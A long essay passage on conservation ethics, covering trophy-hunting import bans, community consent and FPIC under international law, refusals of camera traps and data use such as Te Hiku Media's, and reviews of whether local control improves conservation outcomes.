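Some southern African governments sell foreigners the right to shoot an elephant and take home the tusks. Licensed hunters and poachers both kill the elephant, so people who oppose only one of them must object to something besides the death.

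Botswana has about 130,000 elephants, more than any other country. It suspended trophy hunting in 2014 and resumed it in 2019. In March 2023 the British House of Commons passed a bill to ban the import of trophies from protected species, but the bill ran out of time in the House of Lords. A year later, while Parliament was considering another bill, Botswana's wildlife minister threatened to send 10,000 elephants to Hyde Park so that Londoners could try living with them. In April 2024 President Masisi offered 20,000 to Germany because its environment ministry wanted tighter limits on trophy imports. Namibia and Zimbabwe also opposed the campaigns to restrict imports, as did the Community Leaders Network, which represents rural groups in several southern African countries.

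Opponents of a ban argued that hunting fees pay for conservation and give villages a reason to put up with dangerous animals, including in places that few tourists visit. They also resented countries without elephants telling them how to manage elephants.

Campaigners for a ban think that killing animals for fun is wrong. *Ban lion trophy hunting imports into the UK*, a petition, adds that most lion trophies are adult males, and that when hunters remove them, prides break up and fewer cubs survive. Critics of hunting also say that much of the money never reaches villages. Action Network's *UK GOV*, another petition, reports that 86% of more than 44,000 participants in a government consultation supported a ban. Because people choose whether to answer a consultation, this figure doesn't measure support among Britons in general, let alone among people in Botswana.

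Britain still had no ban in late 2026, although the Labour government had promised one. ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy import ban* (2026) reported in October that the government had issued 41 import permits since July 2024, more of them for African elephants than for any other species. ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy ban timing* (2026) reported that a minister told MPs in November that a ban would come when parliamentary time allowed and that the government could not impose a moratorium in the meantime. The lion petition lists Australia, France, Belgium and the Netherlands as countries that ban lion trophies. Germany had not banned elephant trophies when Masisi left office in November 2024, but European Union rules required importers to have a permit.

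There were only forty-one permits in just over two years, so a British ban alone would probably cost southern African villages little. It could cost them more if larger markets, especially the United States, followed.

Britain is entitled to decide what crosses its border, and people who think trophy hunting is wrong needn't let their country take part in it. But campaigners usually also want fewer hunts, which means changing what happens in Botswana. To justify that, they would have to show that the hunting harms the species, or that killing an animal for sport is wrong wherever it happens. The second argument applies equally to deer stalking in Scotland, and one MP did ask the minister to ban red stag exports.

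### A cull of sacred elephants

A reader who would overrule a village that wants to hunt elephants can test that view by reversing the case. Suppose elephants are destroying a patch of woodland that holds a rare plant, and fences and moving the herd have both failed. The designers have built software that counts the herd from drone pictures and selects animals for a cull. The villagers hold elephants sacred and don't want any killed.

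The table gives the side that each principle favours.

| Ground for the decision | Village wants to hunt, designers object | Designers want to cull, village objects |
|---|---|---|
| A community decides what happens where it lives | Village | Village |
| Killing an elephant wrongs that elephant | Designers | Village |
| No species should die out, and elephants are plentiful | Village | Designers, if the plant would die out |
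| The larger public should prevail | Probably designers | Probably village |

Someone can consistently side with the designers on hunting and with the village on the cull, but only by caring about individual elephants or giving weight to the opinions of distant publics. Such a person agrees with the village about the cull but isn't deferring to it. The survey of conservation priorities suggests that many Britons and Americans would be in this position, since they were more inclined than rural Africans to put individual animals first.

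Respect for religion alone can't justify deferring to the village about the cull while overruling the Waata, who believed that Waaqa had given them elephants to hunt. A further reason could be that hunting kills an animal and reverence doesn't, but that reason rests on concern for elephants, not on respect for religion.

The cases also differ because outsiders carrying out the cull would come to a village and kill something its people worship, while those in the anti-poaching project would try to prevent a killing. Many people think that doing harm needs more justification than failing to prevent it, which supports giving the village a stronger veto over the cull. The veto is still hard to defend if the plant grows nowhere else, because the village would then be deciding for future people as well.

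### What outsiders owe to people who live with elephants

Masisi told the German newspaper *Bild* that his offer of elephants was not a joke, and a serious argument supports it. People in London and Berlin benefit from the survival of elephants and give up almost nothing for it, while farmers in Botswana lose crops and sometimes relatives. If outsiders want the elephants protected, fairness seems to require them to share the burden. A city that wants a farmer's field for a public park has to pay for it, even if the park is an excellent idea.

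A farmer could once have killed a raiding elephant or driven the herd away for good. If the law now forbids this because outsiders wanted it to, those outsiders share responsibility for the losses that the farmer could otherwise have prevented. This is true even if, as a donor might object, elephants raided fields long before anyone in London cared about them. The outsiders don't owe payment for a drought, or for damage that a farmer could easily have avoided by accepting a free fence.

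The argument also doesn't require paying poachers to stop, since an ivory dealer had no right to the tusks. A family that lost its hunting ground has a better claim to payment, and so does a farmer who never hunted. Any scheme that rewards only reformed hunters would be unfair to that farmer.

Suppose elephants eat $12,000 worth of maize a year around a park, and a charity has $50,000 a year for cameras. If the duty is real, the $12,000 is part of the cost of protecting elephants, and the charity should pay it or find someone who will before spending its whole budget on cameras. The state owes a share too, especially if it earns money from tourists. Likewise, Britons who end a village's hunting income through a trophy ban because they want its elephants alive should help to replace that income.

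Payment would not give outsiders the right to decide. A farmer who accepts money for ruined maize has not agreed to photographs, patrols or eviction. Money also cannot fully make up for a death. Sagoff observes that nobody thinks an insurance payment replaces a loved one. A widow who takes compensation may still reasonably want the elephants kept away from her house.

A park's failure to pay a farmer would not justify everything he might do in response. If the park has never compensated him, he has a strong complaint against it and its donors, and good reason to refuse to help them. He may also have a fair case for shooting an elephant in his field if it is one of thousands. But if it is one of the last fifty, killing it would also be a loss to people not yet born, who owe him nothing.

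## Consultation, consent and refusal

When a project asks a farmer about putting cameras on his path, his refusal can stop the cameras only if the project is seeking his consent rather than just his opinion.

Suppose a park plans to put twenty cameras on the trails near a village. It informs residents if it tells them what it will do. It consults them if it asks for their views before making the decision itself. It co-designs the system with them if they share in choices such as which trails to cover and when to delete pictures. It seeks their consent if it will install nothing unless they agree. Residents refuse when they reject the cameras altogether, rather than asking the park to move one away from a well.

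| What the park does | Who can stop the cameras |
|---|---|
| Informs residents | The park and its funders |
| Consults residents | The park and its funders, who may change their minds after listening |
| Co-designs with residents | Whoever the partners agreed could; residents may influence every detail and still have no say over whether to go ahead |
| Seeks residents' consent | The residents, as well as the park and its funders |

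People can refuse in any of these situations, but their refusal is enough to stop the project only if the park needs their consent. Otherwise they have to persuade someone who can stop it, or make it too difficult to continue. Bondi and colleagues want both co-design and consent.

### Who keeps the power to decide

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted American anti-poverty and urban-renewal programmes into eight rungs by how much power they gave poor residents. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Placated residents may sit on a committee and give advice, but officials decide whether to take it. Residents can negotiate with officials only from the sixth rung, partnership, upward. On the top two, delegated power and citizen control,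 they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

A meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, shows that consultation can give a community little say. Officials had drawn up a grant proposal without involving the residents, then presented it to a mostly hostile crowd of 300. They asked for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic, but not on who should control the programme. An observer compared these votes to asking who favours motherhood.

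Consultation went better in Denver, where residents improved a project even though the planners could have ignored them. The planners had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein also described surveys in which poor mothers asked for playgrounds without knowing that free health insurance might have been possible. Villagers near a park could be in the same position if the designers ask only where the cameras should go and don't mention that the money could buy a fence instead.

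As Arnstein admitted, the ladder is a simplification, because neither the officials nor the residents are a uniform group. A chief who gained full control of a camera project might treat the hunting households no better than the park did. People also don't always want more power. A village with no interest in a distant trail may be content just to be told about the cameras.

### When participation serves as approval

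Involving people can make a project look fairer than it is. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing" and points out that international development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. In some cities, developers must hold a workshop to get planning permission, and the experts may then ignore what people say there. If a donor asks for proof of community engagement, a conservation charity has a similar reason to hold a meeting and photograph the audience.

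Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People can participate as workers without knowing it, by producing data that improves a system, as a herder does when his picture helps to train a camera's software. Participation as justice requires a long relationship that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes this as a relationship in which communities help to decide "if and how" anyone should build a model.

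*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example of participation serving as approval. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which made it look as though Africans had a part in colonial rule. A conservation project does something similar if it takes a chief's signature as consent for its cameras when residents cannot remove him.

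Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation cannot replace democratic decisions, especially on matters such as coercive law enforcement. In a park, this means that a workshop with thirty villagers can neither give rangers the right to search people's homes nor allow the villagers to legalise elephant hunting.

Despite these criticisms, a team with a two-year grant should still consult residents, even if it can't promise them a long relationship. Even a short consultation can expose a bad assumption, as it did in Denver. Before the first meeting, the team could publish what residents can change and what will happen if they say no. If residents can change nothing, the team is only informing them and shouldn't describe the meeting as anything more.

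### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim in international law. The United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples repeatedly refers to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). The Declaration doesn't define the phrase, but its parts are fairly easy to apply to a camera project. People can consent only if they are able to refuse. Their consent is free if nobody threatens or bribes them, for instance by hinting that a refusal would delay compensation for their crops. It is prior if they can decide before the authorities approve the project. It is informed if they know who will see the pictures and what will happen to anyone photographed with a snare.

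Article 10 forbids moving people off their land unless they have given their free, prior and informed consent and agreed to fair compensation. This rule would have helped the Waata in 1948.

Article 19 of the Declaration deals with new laws and administrative measures that could affect Indigenous peoples. Before a state adopts one, it must consult them in good faith, through bodies that represent them, "in order to obtain" their FPIC. A park authority's ban on grazing would be such a measure, and its decision to photograph everyone on a trail probably would be too.

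Article 32 uses nearly the same wording for projects that affect Indigenous peoples' land or resources, particularly mining and water projects. It seems to cover cameras on Indigenous land. It less clearly covers a new patrol route in an existing park, unless Indigenous people still have a claim to the park.

Some parks use soldiers against poachers, as Chitwan does in Nepal. Under article 30 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, military activities on Indigenous land require either a relevant public interest or the people's agreement, and the state must consult them beforehand. A government could argue that guarding tigers is police work rather than military activity, but the people living there might experience it the same way.

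The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, had already produced a binding one, the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), known as Convention 169. It binds only the states that have ratified it, which include Nepal but not Kenya. Article 6 requires governments to consult the peoples concerned "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". Article 16 allows relocation only as an exceptional measure and normally requires free and informed consent. If a government can't get that consent, it may still move people after following legal procedures, which may include a public inquiry.

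| Clause | What it covers | If the people say no |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, article 10 | Relocation | The state may not move them |
| Declaration, article 19 | Laws and administrative measures | Disputed |
| Declaration, article 32 | Projects affecting land or resources | Disputed |
| Convention 169, article 6 | Laws and administrative measures | The state may proceed if it sought agreement in good faith |
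| Convention 169, article 16 | Relocation | The state may proceed after legal procedures |

Other clauses of the Convention bear on poaching. Article 23 lists hunting and trapping among the activities that help to maintain these peoples' cultures, and requires governments to strengthen such activities "whenever appropriate". Article 10 requires courts to prefer punishments other than prison. Neither clause creates a right to hunt elephants, since a government could reasonably say that strengthening the hunting of a declining species is not appropriate. But a state that has ratified the Convention would find it harder to treat all snaring only as a crime.

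### Does consent amount to a veto?

The dispute is mostly about articles 19 and 32 of the Declaration. People who deny that these give Indigenous peoples a veto rely on the words "in order to". They argue that a state can consult in good faith in order to obtain consent, be refused, and still have done its duty. Article 10 supports this reading, because it shows that the drafters knew how to write a flat prohibition. Article 29 also requires states to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on Indigenous land without FPIC. The drafters wrote nothing so strict for projects in general. Article 46 also allows the law to limit the Declaration's rights where strictly necessary, for instance to protect the rights of others.

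People who think that Indigenous peoples have the right to block a project rely on the word "consent". They argue that a state that may proceed without agreement is only consulting, and that the drafters could have required only consultation if that was what they meant. Article 26 gives Indigenous peoples the right to own and control their traditional lands, which would mean little if anyone could build there after only consulting them. Article 28 seems to me the best textual support for this side.

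Article 28 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples a right to redress for their land if others have taken, used or damaged it without their free, prior and informed consent. Doing so without that consent is therefore wrong even if the state consulted them.

James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, took a middle position in a 2009 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that article 19 does not create a general veto, but that the need for consent grows with a measure's effect on the people concerned. If the effect would be direct and significant, he held, there is a strong presumption that the measure should not go ahead without their consent. This reading fits the text well because it explains why article 10 is strict about relocation and article 19 is looser about everything else. It leaves open who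 judges the size of the effect, which matters when, for example, a park authority considers a hidden camera trivial and a woman who washes at the stream beside it disagrees.

The word "veto" can also mislead. A homeowner may refuse to have a stranger's camera in the garden, and people don't usually call that a veto. The state can sometimes override the owner, but it has to justify doing so and pay compensation. An Indigenous people with recognised land rights is in much the same position, so some disputes about the veto are about whose land it is.

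### Who holds the right

The right to FPIC belongs to a people as a group, which gives consent through representatives it chooses by its own procedures, under article 18. Neither a charity nor a government-appointed chief whom the people don't accept can consent for them. Individuals also keep their own rights, so if an Ogiek assembly agreed to cameras, a woman could still object to a picture of her on a ranger's phone.

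Convention 169 covers peoples who descend from the inhabitants of a region at the time of conquest, colonisation or the drawing of present borders, and who have kept some of their own institutions. It also covers tribal peoples, whose conditions set them apart and whose own customs or special laws regulate their status. In both cases, a fundamental criterion is whether people identify themselves as Indigenous or tribal.

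Governments in Africa have sometimes replied that all Africans are Indigenous. But Kenya's 2010 constitution specifically includes Indigenous communities that live by hunting or gathering among the country's marginalised communities, and it recognises their ancestral lands as community land. The UN Human Rights Council has cited this constitution as reflecting the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, but also reports that Indigenous peoples in many places still complain of being denied consultation and free, prior and informed consent.

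A farming family that moved to the edge of a park forty years ago probably has no right to FPIC. It may own its land, and national privacy law may protect pictures of its members. The UN's 2018 declaration on the rights of peasants also calls for states to consult rural people in good faith and seek their support before making decisions that may affect them, but it does not require their consent.

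One camera could photograph an Ogiek beekeeper and a farmer from the next valley, but only the beekeeper's people could claim a right to FPIC. That right exists partly because states took land from many Indigenous peoples, but the farmer's privacy matters just as much. A project can legally promise both communities that it will leave if they refuse.

### Two rulings against Kenya

Kenya created a game reserve around Lake Bogoria in the 1970s and removed the Endorois, who had grazed cattle there and held ceremonies by the lake. They took their case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which found in their favour in a decision made public in February 2010. The Commission found that the harm of removing them was disproportionate to any public need the reserve served. It also held that, for projects with a major impact on Endorois territory, the state had to consult the Endorois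 and obtain their free, prior and informed consent.

The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation and let the Endorois reach the lake for grazing and ceremonies, but it could not enforce this. Kenya registered the Endorois' representative council and set up a task force in 2014, but it had not returned the land when the task force's term ended.

In October 2009 the Kenya Forest Service gave the Ogiek thirty days to leave the Mau Forest, saying it needed to conserve the forest as a source of water. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments are binding, ruled against Kenya in the Ogiek case in May 2017. It accepted that protecting a forest could justify limits on people's land rights, but found that Kenya had not shown that the Ogiek were destroying this one. The evidence suggested that logging and the government's grants of land to settlers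 had done more of the damage.

In June 2022 the Court ordered Kenya to give the Ogiek collective title to their land and pay them about 158 million shillings, then worth roughly $1.3 million. The following year, officials evicted hundreds more Ogiek from part of the forest.

Neither case involved AI, but both affect who can approve a conservation project. If the Kenya Wildlife Service invited a team to put cameras in the Mau Forest, the team would be relying on permission from the side that lost a land dispute in court. The ruling also requires the state to produce evidence. A designer who wants to limit Ogiek hunting to protect wildlife should be able to show that their hunting is what threatens it.

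### What happened when people refused

Messok Dja is a forest in the north of the Republic of Congo where the Baka hunt and gather. WWF, which has a policy of respecting free, prior and informed consent, supported a plan to make it a protected area, and the UN Development Programme backed a wider conservation project there. In 2020, the UN programme's own compliance unit reported that the project had not obtained the Baka's consent before work began. WWF had supported a consent process, but only after years of planning, so any consent would hardly have been prior. Many Baka also feared the rangers, who faced allegations of violence, which made it hard for any agreement to be free. The European Commission suspended funding, and the government had not formally created the park when the investigation ended.

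Nobody asked residents in and around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India to consent to camera traps, but residents rejected them anyway. Trishant Simlai, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reported in 2024 that a camera trap had photographed a woman relieving herself in the forest, and that young men working for the forest department had shared the picture on social media. Villagers told Simlai that they then broke and burned every camera trap they could find. They may not have objected in general to counting tigers, and a rule about pictures of people, agreed beforehand, might have satisfied them. India still uses camera traps to count its tigers.

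The campaign against predictive policing in Los Angeles had more success. The city's police used a program called PredPol to forecast where crimes would happen and another called LASER to pick out places and people for extra attention. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, wanted the police to abandon both programs rather than improve them. In March 2019 the department's inspector general found that officers had chosen people for LASER inconsistently, and could not tell from the data whether PredPol reduced crime. The department ended LASER that year and PredPol in April 2020.

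The police chief said the department dropped PredPol because of its cost during the pandemic, so the campaign may not have been the only cause. The coalition also argued that the department's next data programme kept many of the same ideas. Patrol software for parks, like PredPol, learns from records of where officers have already looked, but villagers have fewer ways to fight it. Campaigners in Los Angeles could sue for documents and speak at public meetings of a civilian police commission, while few parks have anything similar.

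Refusal is more effective when a project needs something the community controls, such as land or water. According to Mongabay's *How can Indigenous knowledge reshape AI development?* (2026), Indigenous resistance helped halt a Google data centre in Chile. The UN made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025, and in July 2026 Indigenous leaders warned it that data centres threatened their rights. *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* (Gabay, 2026) reports complaints about pressure on water and inadequate consultation, but also reports that some communities have welcomed the centres for the income. A right to consent also protects communities that want to accept a project.

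### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, controlled Māori-language recordings that few companies could easily collect. It wanted software that could transcribe interviews with elderly speakers. To train the software, the station asked people to read sentences aloud and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku promised to act as a guardian of the recordings, which the speakers would still own. The resulting model was 86% accurate.

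A US translation company then asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku regarded this as "indigenous data theft", according to ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. The station has turned down several companies that wanted to use its data commercially. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected that they would sell the language back to the people colonial schools had beaten for speaking it.

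Te Hiku built its own tools rather than reject the technology, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Anyone who uses the data must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. They may not use it for surveillance or discrimination. As of 2022, no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it.

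Māori views on the matter differed. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on data rights, praised Te Hiku's work but noted that it had a conflict of interest in speaking out against the company, Lionbridge. Te Hiku was collecting recordings for its own software, so it would have benefited from a rival's failure. Its objection may still be right, but the conflict is a reason to ask speakers outside the station too.

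The refusal protected Te Hiku's archive, but it did not keep Māori speech out of other companies' models. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web, more than four times what Te Hiku's competition had gathered. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) compared the release to earlier takings in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They also asked who gave OpenAI access to Indigenous data and the right to build on it, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. A community that withholds its own recordings still has much less power over those already online.

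Some Māori organisations have since tried to control where their data is stored. NIT's *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* describes a network that opened in 2026 and lets them keep data under their own cultural rules, independently of government systems. This would help with new recordings, but not with copies others already have.

### Consent to the use of data

Villagers who agree to cameras may not have agreed to every later use of the pictures. Suppose they allow twenty cameras for a year of anti-poaching work, and each camera takes 100 pictures of people a month. At the end of the year, the park has 24,000 pictures. It might want to give them to the police, add them to a platform that many parks share, or let a company train software on them. The villagers agreed only to the anti-poaching work, so the park needs to ask them again before each of these uses.

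The CARE principles for data about Indigenous peoples are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published them in 2019, and *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll et al., 2020) explains them. CARE was meant to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not require that it benefit the people it describes.

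In the camera project, collective benefit would mean that the pictures help the village too, perhaps by warning farmers of elephants near their fields. Authority to control would give the village a say over who sees the pictures and for how long. Responsibility would require the park to explain how it uses the pictures and to help residents understand and manage the data themselves. Ethics would require the designers to consider harm for as long as the data exist, including after the grant ends.

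The principles address a village's shared interest in information about it, which individual consent forms miss. A risk map contains no names, yet it can lead rangers to visit one village more often than others. Everyone in that village has a stake in the map, including people no camera photographed.

Collective control can also go wrong. If the chief decides which pictures to keep, he could delete a picture of his nephew with a rifle, or keep one that embarrasses a rival. Having an outsider hold the pictures would avoid this. If a woman wants her own picture deleted, the chief's permission to keep it should not override her wishes.

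Consent to data use is also harder to withdraw. A park can take down a camera in an afternoon and delete its pictures, but that does not undo the training of software that has already used them. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori to settle how it could use their data, and that it retrain Whisper without Māori speech and release it again. Such retraining requires the training data and a good deal of computing power. A village that might want its pictures back should therefore decide whether to allow training before it decides on any other use of them.

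## Outcomes of projects run with and without local agreement

A community that can refuse a project can stop one that would have saved animals. How much a refusal harms wildlife and protects people depends on how projects turn out with and without local agreement. Most of the evidence about people comes from interviews and inquiries, while most of the evidence about wildlife is statistical, so the two are hard to weigh against each other.

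### Women and cameras at Corbett

The villagers who burned camera traps at Corbett Tiger Reserve had never agreed to them. Trishant Simlai did fieldwork around the reserve from October 2018 to December 2019 and interviewed 270 people, according to the University of Cambridge. *The Gendered Forest* (2024), by Simlai and Chris Sandbrook, both at Cambridge, describes how cameras and drones affected women there.

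According to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024), women are allowed to enter some areas at the forest's edge to gather firewood and grass. They also go there to get away from drinking and violence at home, and to talk or smoke where the men of the village can't see them. They sing while they work, partly to keep tigers and elephants away. Women told Simlai that they sing and talk more quietly near camera traps because they don't know who is watching or listening.

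A woman who stops singing is more likely to surprise a tiger. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed, but nobody has shown that a camera contributed to her death. Nobody measured how loudly women sang, or how often tigers attacked them, before the cameras arrived. The women's accounts are good evidence that they feel watched and have changed what they do, but only suggestive evidence that this has put them in more danger.

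Some of the misuse was deliberate. Rangers flew drones over women to frighten them out of places where they had a legal right to gather. Local people also used the cameras to police women for smoking and other behaviour they disapproved of, according to Cosmos' *Conservation technologies are used to harass local women*. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai explains that even the most junior forest staff can see camera-trap pictures, and many are on good terms with men in the villages. The photograph of a woman relieving herself could therefore reach people who knew her without spreading far.

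Apart from the burned cameras, Simlai found little organised resistance. He thinks this is because people have worse problems, including tigers that kill them and a state that has taken their land. The forest department also regards some villages as encroachments, so a woman from one of these villages who wanted to complain about a camera would first have to explain why she was in the forest. Simlai told Mongabay India that women had always been afraid of the cameras but had not thought of them as a question of consent. The number of complaints would therefore have been a poor measure of how much people minded the cameras.

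In The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*, the local activist Munish Kumar objects that women don't know where the cameras are. Signs would partly meet this objection but would also help poachers avoid the cameras.

Simlai's interviews don't show how many women changed their habits or how often rangers misused drones. He also thinks the press exaggerated his findings, and points out that his paper never used the word "spy". The forest department accused him of breaking the terms of his research permit. He answered that the permit was for a separate study of the department's staff, and that he didn't need permission to interview people in villages outside the reserve. A union of women from those villages later invited him to speak, which suggests at least some of them recognised what he described. He wants the technology to be regulated rather than banned.

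Someone caused this harm without AI, by looking at an ordinary photograph and passing it on. Software could have made this less likely by deleting pictures of people before anyone saw them, or more likely by finding every picture of a particular woman. *The Future of Conservation Lies in Justice-led Technology* (Longdon, 2021) cites a 2018 survey in which more than 90% of respondents said their camera-trap projects had photographed people, usually by accident. It is therefore normal for a project to have pictures of people, and Corbett probably stands out more for what people did with them.

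### Abuses by rangers

Armed rangers, not cameras, caused the worst documented harm to people. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that WWF-supported rangers had tortured, raped and killed people. WWF then asked an independent panel, chaired by former UN human rights chief Navi Pillay, to examine WWF's role in the reported abuses. The panel published its report on parks in Central Africa, India and Nepal in November 2020.

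The panel found no evidence that WWF staff had directed, joined in or encouraged abuses. But it found that WWF had often failed to follow its own human rights policies, and had kept supporting rangers after hearing of serious allegations against them. Some concerned Salonga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which WWF had helped manage since 2015, and others the forest around Messok Dja. The panel viewed WWF's work in the Central African Republic more favourably, because WWF supported a centre there that helps residents bring complaints.

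African Parks has managed Odzala-Kokoua National Park, in the Republic of Congo, since 2010. In January 2024 a British newspaper and Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, publicised accounts of guards beating and raping Baka people. African Parks, which had hired lawyers to investigate, acknowledged in May 2025 that human rights abuses had occurred in some incidents and that its systems had been inadequate, particularly in its early years at the park. It did not publish the lawyers' report, so outsiders can't tell how many people the guards hurt or how recently.

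Both inquiries were about enforcement, and neither traced the abuses to digital tools. The inquiries still matter to designers of such tools because camera alerts and risk maps change how often rangers meet people, so more accurate alerts will lead to more beatings if the rangers beat suspects.

These cases came to light because journalists and campaigners went looking for abuse, so they don't show how common abuse is or that asking for consent would have prevented it. A village could agree to a park and still suffer from a violent guard, although the villagers might then find it easier to get him dismissed.

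### Local control and results for wildlife

Neil Dawson, a researcher at the University of East Anglia, has led several reviews of whether conservation works better when local people control it. The first, in 2021, covered 169 publications. According to the university's account, published in ECO Magazine as *Indigenous and Local Communities Key to Successful Nature Conservation*, 56% of the studies of locally controlled conservation reported good outcomes for both people and nature, compared with 16% of the studies of conservation under outside control.

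A larger review, *Is it just conservation?* (Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues, 2024), sorted 648 studies of individual sites by the role local people played, from exclusion to full autonomy, much like the rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Some studies reported no results, and the reviewers left out those whose authors or funders were involved in the project. That left 170 studies with results for nature and 288 with results for people.

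| Role of local people | Studies of nature | Clearly good for nature | Studies of people | Clearly good for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 20 | 85% | 7 | 57% |
| Mainly in control | 27 | 74% | 28 | 64% |
| Equal partners | 39 | 64% | 62 | 27% |
| One stakeholder among many | 40 | 18% | 87 | 8% |
| Consulted or compensated | 36 | 25% | 74 | 1% |
| Excluded | 8 | 25% | 30 | 0% |

Where local people were at least equal partners, about 62 of 86 studies (72%) found clearly good results for nature. Where they had less power, about 18 of 84 did (21%). Results for nature were no better when outsiders consulted local people than when they excluded them, although only eight studies covered exclusion. These figures offer little evidence that designers can make a project more effective through consultation alone.

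Local control can include strict rules against hunting. The Dai people of Xishuangbanna, in south-west China, kept about 250 "holy hill" forests where their customs forbade hunting and felling trees. In Zambia, by contrast, the government imposed a hunting and conservation area on the valley Bisa in 1987, overriding institutions that had worked for centuries. The share of hunting income it offered the Bisa made up for little of what they had lost.

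Projects without local support can also fail to meet their own goals. *Reviewing the science on 50 years of conservation* (Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues, 2024) describes the Berau Marine Conservation Area in Indonesia, which the authorities set up in 2005 and had to annul five years later because local communities had no real part in it.

### Why the reviews do not prove cause

Communities and outsiders may control different kinds of places. Suppose there are 100 forests, half of them remote and half near roads. Wildlife does well in 80% of the remote forests and 20% of those near roads, whoever is in charge. Communities run 40 of the remote forests and 10 of the forests near roads, and outsiders run the rest.

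| | Remote forests doing well | Roadside forests doing well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities in charge | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Outsiders in charge | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

In these invented figures, local control appears to double the success rate even though it has no effect. The reviews could instead understate the benefit of local control if governments put their parks on land too steep or dry to farm, because outsiders would then have the easier job.

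Another difficulty is that the sample probably underrepresents customs that failed. Nearly three quarters of the autonomous cases involved customs that had lasted for generations, and a community whose customs let the forest disappear would be unlikely to be included. Of the 20 autonomous cases with results for nature, 11 involved these long-lasting customs. About 7 of the other 9 had good results, so this bias doesn't explain the whole pattern, although nine cases is a very small number.

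The measures of success also vary in quality. Only 22% of the studies with results for nature relied entirely on physical evidence such as forest cover or animal numbers. Another 42% relied on how people behaved or what they believed about the state of nature, and the rest combined both kinds of evidence. People who run their own forest may be more inclined to think it is doing well.

Control also differs from agreement. A village could freely accept a park authority's cameras while having no control over the park, and the reviewers would probably count that village as a stakeholder. Their figures therefore reflect who runs a project more than whether residents consented to it.

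Following the same place as its management changes would be more informative. IIED's *Equitable governance underpins effective conservation* considers 40 papers on projects where the quality of governance had changed, and again associates fairer governance with better results for nature. This rules out some rival explanations, since a forest's roads and soil stay the same when its managers change. Others remain, because a project that gives residents more power may also bring in new money.

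### Who reports success

Reported outcomes may depend partly on who does the research. Of the 662 studies in the review of 50 years of conservation, 94 had a possible conflict of interest, because an author worked on the project or an organisation involved in it had paid for the research. These studies reported good results for both people and nature 65% of the time, compared with 30% for the others.

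The two groups of studies differed most where local people had the least power. Among studies with no apparent conflict, none reported success on both counts when outsiders excluded local people, 19% did when local people were partly involved, and 59% did when they led. Among studies with a possible conflict, at least half reported success at every level of local involvement. A funder who read only those studies would conclude that involving residents makes little difference.

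An organisation may be more willing to pay for research at sites where things are going well, and researchers may not write up their own failures. Dawson and colleagues don't accuse any particular researcher of bias, but a charity's report that its participatory project has succeeded deserves less weight than an outsider's. For the same reason, the field tests of PAWS, which its designers helped to run, deserve less weight than independent tests would.

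The two 2024 reviews share most of their evidence because both began with the same search of 69,246 publications, so they shouldn't count as two separate confirmations. The pattern still holds after the reviewers remove the studies with a possible conflict. This makes it unlikely that giving residents more control usually harms wildlife, though it doesn't prove that the control itself helps.

### Evidence that enforcement works

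The best evidence that patrols save animals comes from the Serengeti in Tanzania. *Effective Enforcement in a Conservation Area* (2006), by Ray Hilborn and colleagues, draws on 50 years of the national park's records. After patrols collapsed in 1977, poaching rose sharply and the numbers of buffalo, elephants and rhinos fell. When patrols increased again from the mid-1980s, poaching declined and the herds began to recover.

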